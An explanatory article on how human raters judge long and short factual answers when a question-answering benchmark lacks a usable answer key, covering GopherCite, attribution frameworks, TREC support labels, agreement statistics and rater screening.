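# How paid raters judge factual answers when a benchmark has no answer key

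## Why do some question benchmarks have no answer key?

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure how well a language model answers. Most benchmarks come with an answer key, a list of correct answers (also called the ground truth), and a short program compares the model's output with the key. Marking this way costs almost nothing, and two laboratories that mark the same output get the same score. But it works only when someone can write down in advance what a correct answer looks like. Otherwise, researchers often pay people, known as raters, to read and judge the answers.

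An early example is GopherCite, a DeepMind language model built to answer questions and support each answer with a word-for-word quotation, usually from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) tested it on questions from two well-known benchmarks, Natural Questions and ELI5. Both benchmarks come with stored answers, but the researchers still hired raters, citing the "lack of ground truth targets" for answers of this kind.

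### Jellyfish and the right ventricle

On the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, people ask for explanations simple enough for a small child. In 2019, Fan, Jernite and colleagues turned about 272,000 of its threads into *ELI5*, a benchmark for long-form question answering, which means answering in sentences or paragraphs. One of the questions is "How do jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems?" The stored answer is 327 words long. It mentions a rough nervous system and innate behaviours, then adds that most jellyfish live short lives and that they are over 95% water. Another writer could answer the question better by describing the loose ring of neurons around the rim of the bell and leaving out the water, but a program that compares the two texts could not detect that the new answer was better.

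*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) is a collection of queries that people typed into Google. Annotators saw a query with a Wikipedia page and marked a long answer, typically a paragraph containing everything needed, and inside it a short answer, typically a name or phrase. For the query "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle", the obvious short answer is "to the lungs", which a program can look for.

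Even this question drew 11 distinct short answers from 25 annotators, all of them correct. Six chose "to the lungs", four "the lungs" and four "lungs". Another six gave more precise answers, such as a phrase about the pulmonary valve and the main pulmonary arteries, and the last five decided that the page had no adequate short answer. But this was the most extreme case the researchers saw. Across their sample, the three most popular short answers to a question covered 90% of the short answers that annotators gave. A key with a few variants therefore covers most short answers in Natural Questions, while the jellyfish question has no comparable set of answers.

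### What the stored answers lack

The most obvious problem is that a question can have many good answers, and the key holds few of them. Fan and colleagues found that 63% of their ELI5 questions had at least one other reply that met their own standard for a valid answer. These replies also differ more than independent answers would. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) pointed out in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* that Reddit users can read the existing replies before they write, and may want to add a different perspective.

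Short-answer keys have this problem too. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) judged by hand 12 models' answers to 301 questions from an open version of Natural Questions. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that tended to reply in full statements, scored 12.6% when a program accepted only exact matches with the key, and 71.4% when people judged its answers. For a question about Beijing's former name, the key listed "Peking", so the program rejected "Jicheng", which is also correct. About half of the mismatches were the same answer in other words, and more lenient matching could fix most of these. It would help much less with another fifth, which came from questions with an open list of answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, where the key omitted the Postal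 Service.

GopherCite faced a different problem because its output has two parts, an answer and a quotation. Menick and colleagues wanted to know whether the answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and whether the quotation supported it (was enough to establish all of it). The Natural Questions key pairs a short answer with a paragraph, but that paragraph comes from one Wikipedia page as it stood in 2018, while GopherCite drew on whatever Google Search returned. A sentence from a cardiology textbook could be good evidence about the right ventricle and match nothing in the key. Even a good quotation from the right page might not match, since the annotators of Natural Questions picked out seven different passages of a single Wikipedia article for a question about light-bulb filaments. A complete key would have to list every passage on the web that would be enough evidence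 for an answer. ELI5 had no trusted answers that came with evidence.

Some stored answers are wrong because they have gone out of date. A benchmark released in 2023 gives China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is by looking up current answers on the web. They classed 10.19% of the Natural Questions items they examined as time-sensitive, and found that 24.19% of those had an outdated answer by July 2025. That is about 2.5% of the items examined, and the true figure may well be lower, because the look-up procedure was right only about 90% of the time. Age alone is therefore a modest problem for Natural Questions. Other stored answers were wrong from the start. Four experts who reviewed a sample of the benchmark's short answers judged 16% of them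 wrong.

In ELI5, the stored answer is the reply with the most votes. A thread qualified if the question and at least one reply each had only two more votes for than against. Fan and colleagues still judged that 94.5% of the 500 replies they read fully addressed the question. The main weakness of this key is that votes record which reply readers liked, which is no reason to mark down a model that explains the matter differently.

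### Why counting shared words does not help

Researchers long hoped to get around the problem with word-overlap scores, which don't require an exact match but give partial credit for the words an output shares with a stored answer. The usual choice for long answers is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Fan and colleagues used ROUGE for ELI5. They knew that a question can have many good answers, but still found the score useful for ranking related models over the whole benchmark.

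Krishna and colleagues tested ROUGE-L with deliberately useless answers, each consisting of an ELI5 question copied five times. These scored 20.0, above two published systems that scored 16.1 and 18.5. The longest human answer to each question scored 21.2 when compared with the other human answers. The researchers' own system scored 24.4, so it appeared to beat people. But when volunteers saw the system's answer next to the human one, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, with the rest ties.

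A long answer to a question about jellyfish will contain "jellyfish", "brain" and "nervous", and so will the question. Two good explanations may have little else in common. The score therefore rewards length and the vocabulary of the topic, and it separates nonsense from a good human answer by barely one point. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result with a newer model. A system that returned the top search result unchanged scored 19.1 on ELI5, compared with 20.6 for ChatGPT.

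Automatic scores did a little better in later comparisons, but only on some datasets. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), every automatic score agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) found that ROUGE-L followed human ratings closely on one set of long answers, WikiEval, and poorly on another, Antique. On a third, ASQA, exact matching did relatively well and even beat language models acting as judges. ASQA consists of ambiguous factual questions, and its key lists the short facts that a full answer should contain, so a program can search a long answer for each of them. A question that needs a long answer can therefore have a key if someone can list the required facts beforehand, which is often not possible for the "why" and "how" questions that make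 up most of ELI5.

### What researchers can do instead

Instead of hiring raters, researchers can use a model judge, which is a language model that labels answers. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) reports that model judges had become the state of the art for marking the wordy answers of current models, but that many researchers could not afford the computing power to run them.

Researchers can also build a key in the form of a checklist for each question, as Gao and colleagues did for ELI5. They had a language model extract three short claims from each stored Reddit answer, then had a second model check whether a new answer implied each claim. The copied search result that nearly matched ChatGPT on ROUGE-L covered only 3% of the claims, compared with ChatGPT's 12%. In a hand check, 112 of 120 claims were relevant and faithful to the Reddit answer, and the second model was right about 80% of the time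 when judging whether an answer implied a claim. The low scores suggest a limitation of this method. The claims come from one forum reply, so a good answer that makes three other points scores zero, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their claims may not cover every possible answer.

Human raters are still common, though less dominant than they were. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed papers from the main computational-linguistics conferences that deal with long generated text of any kind, including answers to questions. By its count, the number of these papers using human evaluation nearly doubled, from 446 in 2023 to 872 in 2025, but their share fell from 61% of 731 papers to 43% of 2,018. Model judges seem to have become more common over the same years, but human labels still matter when models do the judging because researchers typically test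 the models against them.

### Checking raters against each other

Without a key, researchers cannot look up whether a rater's label is correct. Instead, they usually have a second rater label the same answers and measure agreement, the percentage of answers that both raters label the same way. Agreement is easy to interpret but can make raters seem more reliable than they are. If nearly all the answers are good, two raters who label almost every answer "good" will agree almost every time, even if they haven't read the answers.

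Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here "observed" is the agreement that the two raters reached. "Chance" is the agreement to expect if each rater kept to their own overall rate of yes and no but handed out the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give. Suppose that two raters judge 100 answers, in one case where most answers are good and in another where half are:

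| | Mostly good answers | Half good, half bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say yes | 85 | 45 |
| Both say no | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the left-hand column, each rater says yes to 90 answers and no to 10. By chance, they would both say yes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both say no 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. In the right-hand column, each rater says yes to half the answers, so chance agreement is 50% and the same 90% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.80.

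The drop from 0.80 to 0.44 reflects a real difference between the two pairs of raters, not just the formula. In the lopsided case, at least one rater rejected each of 15 answers, but both rejected only 5 of them. In the balanced case, both rejected 45 of 55. The first pair is therefore much less dependable for finding bad answers, which the 90% agreement rate doesn't show. Lopsided labels are also to be expected with a good model, since most of its answers deserve a yes.

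In Mei and colleagues' own survey, annotators filled in a questionnaire about each paper. They reached 81% agreement on the yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. On multiple-choice questions with a single answer, they agreed only 69% of the time, but kappa was 0.52, which implies that they were less likely to agree by chance on these. For more than two raters, researchers use related measures, chiefly Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff's alpha can also handle missing labels.

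## What exactly is a rater asked to judge?

High agreement means little if the question put to raters was vague or wasn't the one the researchers cared about. Menick and colleagues printed the full instructions for GopherCite's raters, so readers can check what the labels mean. Each screen showed a question and two attempted answers. Each answer's evidence appeared in a separate box, as a quotation under the title of the page it came from. The researchers warned raters that the answers came from an "untrustworthy" model. They left out the page's web address because they wanted raters to judge the quotation without researching its source.

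### Plausible, supported and preferred

For each answer, raters ticked one box if it was plausible and another if it was supported. An answer is plausible if it would be "a reasonable reply to the question if you were having a conversation". It fails if it is off-topic or incoherent, or if the rater is unsure whether it makes sense as a reply. A plausible answer doesn't have to be probably true, so almost any date is a plausible answer to a question about when something happened.

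An answer counted as supported if the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". Raters had to reject an answer if they needed any extra information to be convinced, or if the evidence had nothing to do with the question or the answer. They could consider the page title, which helps when a quotation doesn't name its subject. The instructions include an example that the researchers called nearly perfect. The question is what angle the earth is tilted at, the answer is "23.4°", and the evidence is a sentence from Wikipedia's article on axial tilt that gives this figure for the earth.

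Two of GopherCite's failures show why the researchers needed both tests. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it answered that strawberries are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and it quoted a web page containing this statement. The answer is supported, but it only repeats what the questioner already knew, so raters marked it as not plausible. When asked for the day on which the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted lines about New Zealand's defeat at Stradey Park. The answer is plausible because a date is a reasonable reply, but it is unsupported because the quoted lines contain no date.

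An unsupported answer can still be right. One question asked for a town in West Yorkshire on the river Aire with a rugby league team. GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence about the town's rugby league team that didn't mention the county or the river. Raters marked the answer as plausible but not supported. GopherCite's main score is the supported-and-plausible rate, the percentage of questions whose answers raters judged to be both, so this correct answer counts as a failure.

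Raters then chose the answer they preferred. If only one answer had both ticks, they had to choose it. Otherwise they could decide for themselves, with guidance to favor answers that were helpful, written in natural English and required less reading. They could also declare a tie between two good or two bad answers, or say they were unsure, and they had to explain their decision in at least seven words. The comparison is useful because the two boxes cannot separate answers that both pass or both fail.

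"Preferred" had a different meaning, however, when the researchers compared GopherCite's answers with human answers from Reddit. They merged each answer and its evidence into one text and dropped the question about support. Raters could now see web addresses and use them to guess how reliable a source was. They were also told that detailed answers are better, up to a point, whereas the main task had favoured less reading. The researchers noted that raters in this comparison often chose by the structure of an answer rather than its content. Preference rates from the two tasks therefore can't be compared directly.

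### How much may raters use what they know?

The instructions for the main task can conflict. Menick and colleagues told raters to use only the information in the app and to assume that Wikipedia is always correct, but also to mark an answer as unsupported "if you happen to know the answer is false". If a Wikipedia quotation clearly backs an answer that a rater knows to be wrong, the answer is supported under the assumption about Wikipedia but unsupported if the rater's own knowledge counts.

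The instructions are probably best read as letting raters use outside knowledge to reject an answer but never to approve one. Such a rule makes sense because the ratings also served as training data, and a rater who approved a known falsehood would have been rewarding the model for it. But the rule also makes the label depend on the rater. A rater who could think of another fruit with its seeds on the outside would have had to mark the strawberry answer as unsupported, while a colleague who couldn't would have marked it as supported, and both would have followed the instructions correctly. The instructions also describe the evidence as always coming from Wikipedia, although GopherCite quoted other websites too, and raters had no rule for how far to trust a source such as a page of strawberry trivia.

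More recent studies tend to exclude outside knowledge altogether. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had veterinarians and veterinary students check claims about animal medicine against quoted excerpts, and told them to ignore whether a claim was actually correct. Research assistants followed much the same rule in *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026). This makes the measurement cleaner, because an experienced vet will already know many of the drug doses, and if that knowledge counted, the label would mix the quality of the evidence with the truth of the claim. However, the raters best able to spot a false answer must accept it if the excerpt supports it.

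Even with such a rule, what raters already know affects their judgements. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (Muller, Wieting and colleagues, 2023) collected judgements in several languages. One item asked how many countries there are in the United States of America. The answer was "50", and the source passage described the US as a country composed of 50 states. English-speaking raters accepted the passage as support, but Telugu-speaking raters, who saw the item in translation, did not. The researchers suspect that people familiar with the US took "countries" to mean states. That is a guess about a single example, but it is plausible, and neither group was being careless.

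### Attributable to Identified Sources

Muller and colleagues took their task from a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources, which many later studies also use or adapt. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) developed the framework in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Under its central test, a statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to this source, [statement]."

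The test works only on a statement with a clear meaning, and many answers have no clear meaning outside their conversation. Suppose a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies "25 years old". These three words can't be true or false on their own. The listener has to expand them to "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Linguists call this expanded version an explicature. It keeps the meaning the words had in the conversation but can be understood without it. Some statements, such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", also depend on when someone makes them.

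Rashkin and colleagues therefore define a sentence as attributable, in a given context and at a given time, if it meets four conditions:

1. The system provides one or more parts of a source along with the sentence.
2. The sentence is interpretable, meaning that its meaning in this context is clear.
3. Its explicature is a complete statement, as opposed to a question, for example.
4. An ordinary listener would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to these parts of the source, ..." followed by the explicature.

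In the Harrison example, the source is a paragraph that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but a reader can work it out from the dates, so the reply is attributable. The definition allows some inference, and the researchers admit that people will disagree about how much. Their example of a hard case is the statement that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes, with a source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films. The times add up to 558, but the listener must know that these three films make up the trilogy.

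Raters answer two yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, so they don't need to learn the formal definition. They first see the answer and any earlier conversation, with the source hidden, and decide whether all the information in the answer is interpretable. If they say no, the item ends. If they say yes, they see the source and decide whether it fully supports all of that information.

The source is hidden at first because readers tend to fill in what an unclear answer leaves out. One answer to a question about who sings in the film "Walk Hard" begins "he and John C. Reilly sang all the songs", and nobody can tell who "he" is. A rater with the source open might find a likely name there and approve a sentence that would confuse the user. Rashkin and colleagues report that hiding the source was crucial for keeping raters strict in their experiments. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026)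 gives another reason to check clarity separately. Its 15 expert raters often found the claims of one system, Elicit, confusing. When Elicit's claims were excluded, the experts' agreement with a model judge on whether a claim was fully supported rose from 69% to 75%.

The question about support is strict too. In an example from the instructions, the system answers that the New York subway first opened "in late 1904", but the source gives only the year. The correct label is "not fully attributable" because the source doesn't support the word "late". The same label applies when the source contradicts part of an answer. For example, an answer might say that six basketball players have each won an award four times, when the source credits four of them with three wins.

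Attribution leaves out some of what Menick and colleagues wanted to measure. Rashkin and colleagues told raters to ignore whether the source is trustworthy and whether the answer is relevant to the question, intending other measures to cover both. GopherCite's strawberry answer would pass their whole procedure because it is clear and the source contains it. Being interpretable is a much lower bar than being plausible, so a study that reports only attribution can give a high score to a system that repeatedly fails to address the question.

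Rashkin and colleagues calculate the attribution rate only over answers that passed the first stage, so that rate alone doesn't show what share of all answers were attributable. They tested a small language model, T5, on conversational questions before and after training it for the task. Raters found 43% of its answers interpretable before training and 99% after. Among those interpretable answers, the attribution rates were 82.6% and 87.9%. Multiplying the two rates shows that about 36% of all answers were both interpretable and attributable before training, compared with 87% after. Both rates exclude items that raters flagged as unratable, for example because judging the source took expert knowledge of chemistry.

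### Whole answers, sentences or single claims

In both GopherCite and the attribution framework, one unsupported detail makes the whole answer fail. Rashkin and colleagues point out, for summaries, that judging the whole text lets a rater catch two accurate statements that mislead together, for instance by putting events in the wrong order. A rater who sees the statements one at a time would miss this.

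But a whole-answer verdict gets harsher as answers get longer. If each claim a system makes has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with one claim passes 95% of the time but an answer with 20 claims passes only 36% (0.95^20), even though its claims are just as reliable. This hardly mattered for GopherCite, which gave short answers with a single quotation, but it matters a great deal for current systems that write several paragraphs with dozens of citations.

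Researchers who study long answers therefore usually divide them into smaller parts. The TREC RAG Track, a yearly evaluation of systems that answer from retrieved documents, has them judged sentence by sentence. Kartáč and colleagues had a language model split 1,022 passages, most of them about a sentence long, into 4,068 single claims, about four per passage. Raters then answered yes or no for each claim.

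When raters judge single claims, researchers can also give some claims more weight than others. Kartáč and colleagues asked their raters to judge, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much harm could follow if a claim were wrong and a vet acted on it. A wrong drug dose, for example, might be a 5. In the score they propose, an unsupported claim at level 5 counts against an answer about 50 times as much as one at level 1, while a plain percentage would count both equally.

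The weak point is splitting the answer into separate claims. In *GANDR* (2026), two law-trained annotators labelled 148 single assertions from legal answers as supported, partial, unsupported or miscited. The system under test had extracted these assertions itself, so the annotators could not notice any it had left out. Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs, so raters may again not know who "he" refers to.

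Studies also differ in how much of the source counts as evidence. GopherCite's raters saw one quotation. TREC's raters see a passage of roughly 500 to 1,000 characters, and the model judge in *InsightRAG* (2026) received the complete text of the cited paper. This can change the result a lot. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models to answer clinical questions from medical guidelines and to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A model judge found that the quotations of one model, Claude Opus 5, fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. When the researchers looked for better quotations in the guideline sections the model had read, the figure rose to 85.1%. For most of the unsupported claims, the model had good evidence close by but quoted too little of it. The first figure measures how many claims a reader can verify from the attached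 quotations alone, and the second is closer to how well the claims reflect the guidelines.

### What to do with partial support

A yes-or-no question forces raters to treat an answer with one imprecise word like an answer that is entirely made up. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale with three labels. A sentence has full support if the cited passage backs all of its information, partial support if the passage backs some of it, and no support if the passage is irrelevant and backs none of it. A sentence without a citation is automatically labeled as having no support.

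The organisers kept this scale the following year. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a passage about the history of sport that mentions Jackie Robinson's entrance into baseball. One sentence that cites the passage states that events such as Robinson breaking racial barriers continue to resonate, and that racial inequality remains a critical concern. The passage partially supports that sentence, but it does not support a sentence about how COVID-19 disrupted training and sponsorship.

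To turn the labels into a score, the organisers give full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. They then calculate two averages:

weighted precision = sum of the weights / number of citations judged

weighted recall = sum of the weights / number of sentences in the answer

An answer might have three sentences, A, B and C. The passage cited for A partially supports it, the passage cited for B fully supports it, and C has no citation. Partial support has a weight of 0.5 and full support a weight of 1, so the total is 1.5. Weighted precision divides this total by the two citations, giving 0.75, and weighted recall divides it by the three sentences, giving 0.5. The missing citation lowers only recall. The track reports both measures because a system that cites a source for only one sentence can have perfect precision, if the source fully supports that sentence, but very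 poor recall.

Thakur and colleagues want precision to penalise systems that cite too much. It can't do this well, because a sentence may have up to 20 citations and the budget covered judging only the first. A good citation followed by 19 useless ones scores the same as the good citation alone, and a sentence whose only good citation comes second may score zero. If every sentence has at least one citation, precision and recall are identical.

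The weight of 0.5 for partial support is a convention, and the results depend on it. When the 2024 raters worked without help from a model, they gave 6,742 labels: 2,752 for full support, 1,652 for partial support and 2,338 for no support. The systems' citations succeeded 41% of the time if partial support gets no credit, 53% if it gets half credit and 65% if it gets full credit.

This choice can also change which system looks better. In Zhang and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5 is slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 mini if partial support counts as success, with 97.7% of claims against 96.1%. If only full support counts, GPT-5.4 mini leads by 60.3% to 37.1%. A reader who sees only a "support rate" can't tell whether it includes partial support. *InsightRAG*, for example, reports a "Supported" rate that combines full and partial support.

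Even the label "fully supported" has no fixed meaning. At TREC, the source must support all the information in a sentence. In the instructions for a model judge in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), it must support "most information", and the statement must be almost identical to part of the source. Finer scales don't necessarily help. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) uses five levels of support. A snippet gets level 5 if it completely supports the claim, and level 4 if the support is good but the claim leaves out some of the snippet's points. A short claim taken from a long snippet fits both descriptions.

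### Rules for borderline cases

Raters also need to know which way to lean when they are unsure. *MULTATTNATTRIB* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of questions about long documents with text and pictures, where each answer comes with the evidence for it. Student volunteers checked 689 of the items. They were to accept the evidence if it supported at least one fact in the answer, reject it if it contradicted any part, and "err on the side of support for borderline cases".

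The subway answer shows how far apart these instructions are. The answer is that the subway opened in late 1904, and the source gives only 1904. Rashkin and colleagues supply their own verdict, and the others follow from the instructions:

| Instructions | Label for "late 1904" | Counts as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Menick and colleagues | Not supported | 0 |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Not fully attributable | 0 |
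| Thakur and colleagues | Partial support | 0.5 |
| *InsightRAG* | Partially supported, reported as "Supported" | 1 |
| Tran and colleagues | Supports the answer | 1 |

Tran and colleagues' volunteers judged the evidence supportive in 91.9% of cases. The researchers describe this figure as an upper bound on the share of items whose evidence is fully sufficient, because partial support was enough and doubtful cases went in favour of the evidence. The true share can't be worked out from these labels, since the volunteers had no way to record that support was only partial.

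The 91.9% also depends on how the researchers combined the raters' judgements. Two volunteers judged each item. Both accepted the evidence for 595 of the 689 items, both rejected it for 18, and they disagreed about the other 76. The published rate averages all the individual judgements, so each disputed item counts as half. The rate would be 86% if an item needed both votes to pass, and 97% if it needed only one.

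## How is a rating run carried out, and what scores has it produced?

A study's score depends partly on whom the researchers allow to rate, how they check whether raters understand the task, how many raters see each answer, and how they combine the raters' judgements. Menick and colleagues documented these decisions for GopherCite in enough detail to follow the whole run.

### From 100 applicants to 24 raters

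The researchers recruited raters on a crowdsourcing platform, accepting only people who lived in the UK, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. They gave 100 of these people 20 comparisons to judge, each with a question from Natural Questions and two answers. To pass, a rater had to match the researchers' earlier judgments of the same comparisons at least 85% of the time when marking answers as plausible and supported, and at least 85% of the time when choosing the preferred answer. Only 24 passed. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113, and the researchers invited the same people back throughout the project.

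Twenty comparisons is a short test, so luck plays a part. If none of the 20 is a tie, a rater needs to match the researchers' preferred answer 17 times. A rater whose long-run agreement with the researchers is 80% would still get 17 or more about 41% of the time, while one whose agreement is 90% would fail about 13% of the time. Raters also had to pass the part of the test covering the two boxes, which makes a lucky pass less likely, but the pool probably still included some people whose true agreement was below 85%.

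Screening raters makes their labels more consistent. GopherCite's instructions left room for interpretation, and raters who read them the way the researchers did produced labels that measured what the researchers intended. This mattered even more because the researchers also used the labels as training data.

The researchers' own mistakes can become part of the test. If they accepted a weak quotation, a rater who noticed the weakness lost a mark. The 76 people who failed the first round presumably included careless raters, but perhaps also careful ones who disagreed with the researchers about hard cases, and a failing score doesn't show which they were. Because the researchers selected people for agreeing with them, high agreement within the pool is weaker evidence that the labels are right. Menick and colleagues mention one such blind spot. Their data hardly dealt with evidence taken from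 satire or fiction, so their quality checks did not reveal that raters would sometimes accept it.

### Attention checks and votes

Attention checks avoid much of this problem because they use items whose correct label is hardly in dispute. Whenever raters joined a new GopherCite experiment, they read the instructions and some examples, then judged four easy cases. After each case they saw the correct labels with an explanation, so the checks also served as final training. The researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who got fewer than three of the four right. About 85% of people passed, compared with 24% in the first screening round. Such checks remove people who don't read or who misunderstand the task, but not people who judge hard cases differently from the researchers.

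Raters from the screened pool supplied all the training data and judged the test answers for the Natural Questions benchmark. For the ELI5 benchmark, the researchers recruited raters from outside the pool and relied only on attention checks.

Three people from the screened pool rated each Natural Questions answer. Six people rated each ELI5 answer, because the researchers expected to lose some ratings to failed attention checks. The majority rating decided the result in both cases, and a tie on whether an answer was both supported and plausible counted as a failure.

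The tie rule makes a six-person vote a little stricter than a three-person vote. If each rater has a 50% chance of accepting an answer, it passes half the time with three raters but only 34% of the time with six, because it then needs at least four votes. If one of the six fails the attention check, five votes remain and the chance goes back up to 50%. The rule hardly matters in clearer cases. An answer that 80% of raters would accept passes about 90% of the time with either three votes or six.

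### What GopherCite scored in 2022

Raters judged answers from the best version of GopherCite to be both supported and plausible for 80.0% of 115 questions from Natural Questions and 66.9% of 121 questions from ELI5. GopherCite was built on a language model from 2021, so these scores are dated, but they are still useful because the researchers also had raters judge human-written answers and some deliberately bad evidence.

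For Natural Questions, the human-written version combined the short answer from the key with the paragraph the benchmark's annotators had marked. It scored 83.5%, compared with 80.0% for GopherCite. That is a difference of four questions out of 115, which is well within the margin of error.

GopherCite reached 80.0% by writing 64 answers to each question and having a second model, called a reward model, pick the best. When the researchers took the first answer instead, the rate was only 50.4%. The reward model was trained on more than 33,000 comparisons to predict which answer raters would prefer. GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when the reward model gave its best answer a low score. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, the rate among those it attempted rose above 90% on Natural Questions and above 80% on ELI5.

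This process probably inflates the Natural Questions score somewhat. The reward model was trained on the choices of the screened pool of raters, and the same pool then judged the test answers. GopherCite's answers were therefore selected to fit its judges' preferences, an advantage the human-written answers did not have. The ELI5 score is less prone to this bias because its raters were new. The 13-point gap between the two benchmarks can't be attributed to harder questions alone, because the raters and the number of votes also changed.

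Raters also chose between GopherCite's answers and human ones, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. GopherCite scored 49.5% against the short human answers in the Natural Questions key and 42.9% against longer, popular Reddit answers that included a link. These results fit the other scores, although the Reddit comparison used different instructions.

### What deliberately bad evidence shows about the raters

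For Natural Questions, Menick and colleagues took the correct answers from the key and paired them with evidence of varying quality:

| Answer | Evidence | Supported and plausible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the key | Random sentence from the right Wikipedia article | 3.5% |
| From the key | First sentence of the article | 19.1% |
| From the key | Sentence with the most similar wording | 51.3% |
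| From the key | Paragraph marked by annotators | 83.5% |
| GopherCite's best | Quotation chosen by GopherCite | 80.0% |

The first four rows have the same answers, so only the evidence can explain the differences in their scores. If raters had ticked both boxes without reading, or had approved answers because they already knew them to be right, random sentences would have scored far higher than 3.5%. That figure is four questions out of 115, and the raters may have been right about those too, because some of the articles are so short that a random sentence can contain the answer. The steady rise down the table suggests that raters responded to the quality of the evidence and weren't just rejecting obvious nonsense.

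Answers taken from the key scored 83.5%. Raters rejected 19 of them, even though they were shown with paragraphs that other people had picked out as containing the answer. Some of these rejections may be rater errors, and some may reflect wrong or outdated entries in the key. Either way, a perfect system would probably not have scored 100% with these raters, so 83.5% is a fairer yardstick for GopherCite than 100%.

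However, a random sentence is easy to reject, so these tests show that the raters paid attention but are much weaker evidence of whether they would notice a quotation that supports all but one detail of an answer. The tests also cover only the screened raters. For ELI5, the comparison answers came from Gopher, the language model the researchers had used to build GopherCite. The researchers gave Gopher a few examples to imitate instead of training it for the task, and nobody knew in advance which of its answers should fail.

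### WebGPT's contractors

OpenAI had run a similar project shortly before, described in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). Its researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to answer questions, mostly from ELI5, by searching the web and quoting its sources. They hired 56 contractors, ten through the freelance site Upwork and 46 through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Most contractors had at least an undergraduate degree.

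Nakano and colleagues gave each candidate a paid trial of a few hours and checked the work by hand, rather than setting a pass mark for agreement. They also judged about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every contractor to monitor agreement throughout the project. Contractors agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. These figures can't be compared with GopherCite's 85% threshold, because Nakano and colleagues counted a neutral verdict paired with a non-neutral one as half an agreement, while Menick and colleagues excluded ties.

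Five of the contractors provided about half of the data, so counting the contractors overstates how many people shaped the result. If one of those five had an unusual preference in answers, the model would have learned much of it.

A comparison took about ten minutes and had up to seven steps:

1. Read the question and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
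3. Rate how trustworthy those references are.
4. Mark how well each claim in the answer is supported, and whether it is relevant.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, useful information and coherence.
7. Choose the more useful answer overall, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

Two of these rules differ from GopherCite's. WebGPT's contractors had to judge how reliable sources were, whereas GopherCite's raters were told to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. WebGPT's contractors could also count a claim as supported without a reference if it was common knowledge. Neither project expected raters to do their own research for these judgements.

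For most of the project, contractors had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, they could go straight to the final verdict, the only part the researchers used for training. The earlier steps made contractors look at each claim before choosing. Towards the end, the researchers removed the option to flag questions because they felt contractors were using it too often.

In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred WebGPT's best answers to those that contractors had written with the same web-browsing tool. The figure was 69% against the top-voted Reddit answers, but that comparison used a different procedure. The researchers removed all references from WebGPT's answers, because Reddit answers rarely have any, and hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed instructions. These contractors received a short page of instructions to judge which answer was more accurate,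 easier to follow and more helpful, and to look up any claim that wasn't obvious to them. The researchers wanted ratings closer to the judgement of ordinary readers, who might not share OpenAI's criteria.

Nakano and colleagues considered the 56% more meaningful, for good reasons. Facts are hard to check without references, even with a search engine. Raters had so few instructions that nobody can be sure what they based their choices on. WebGPT's style also differed from that of Reddit users, so raters may have been able to tell which answer was which. Finally, many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort replies, which makes the top-voted answer easier to beat.

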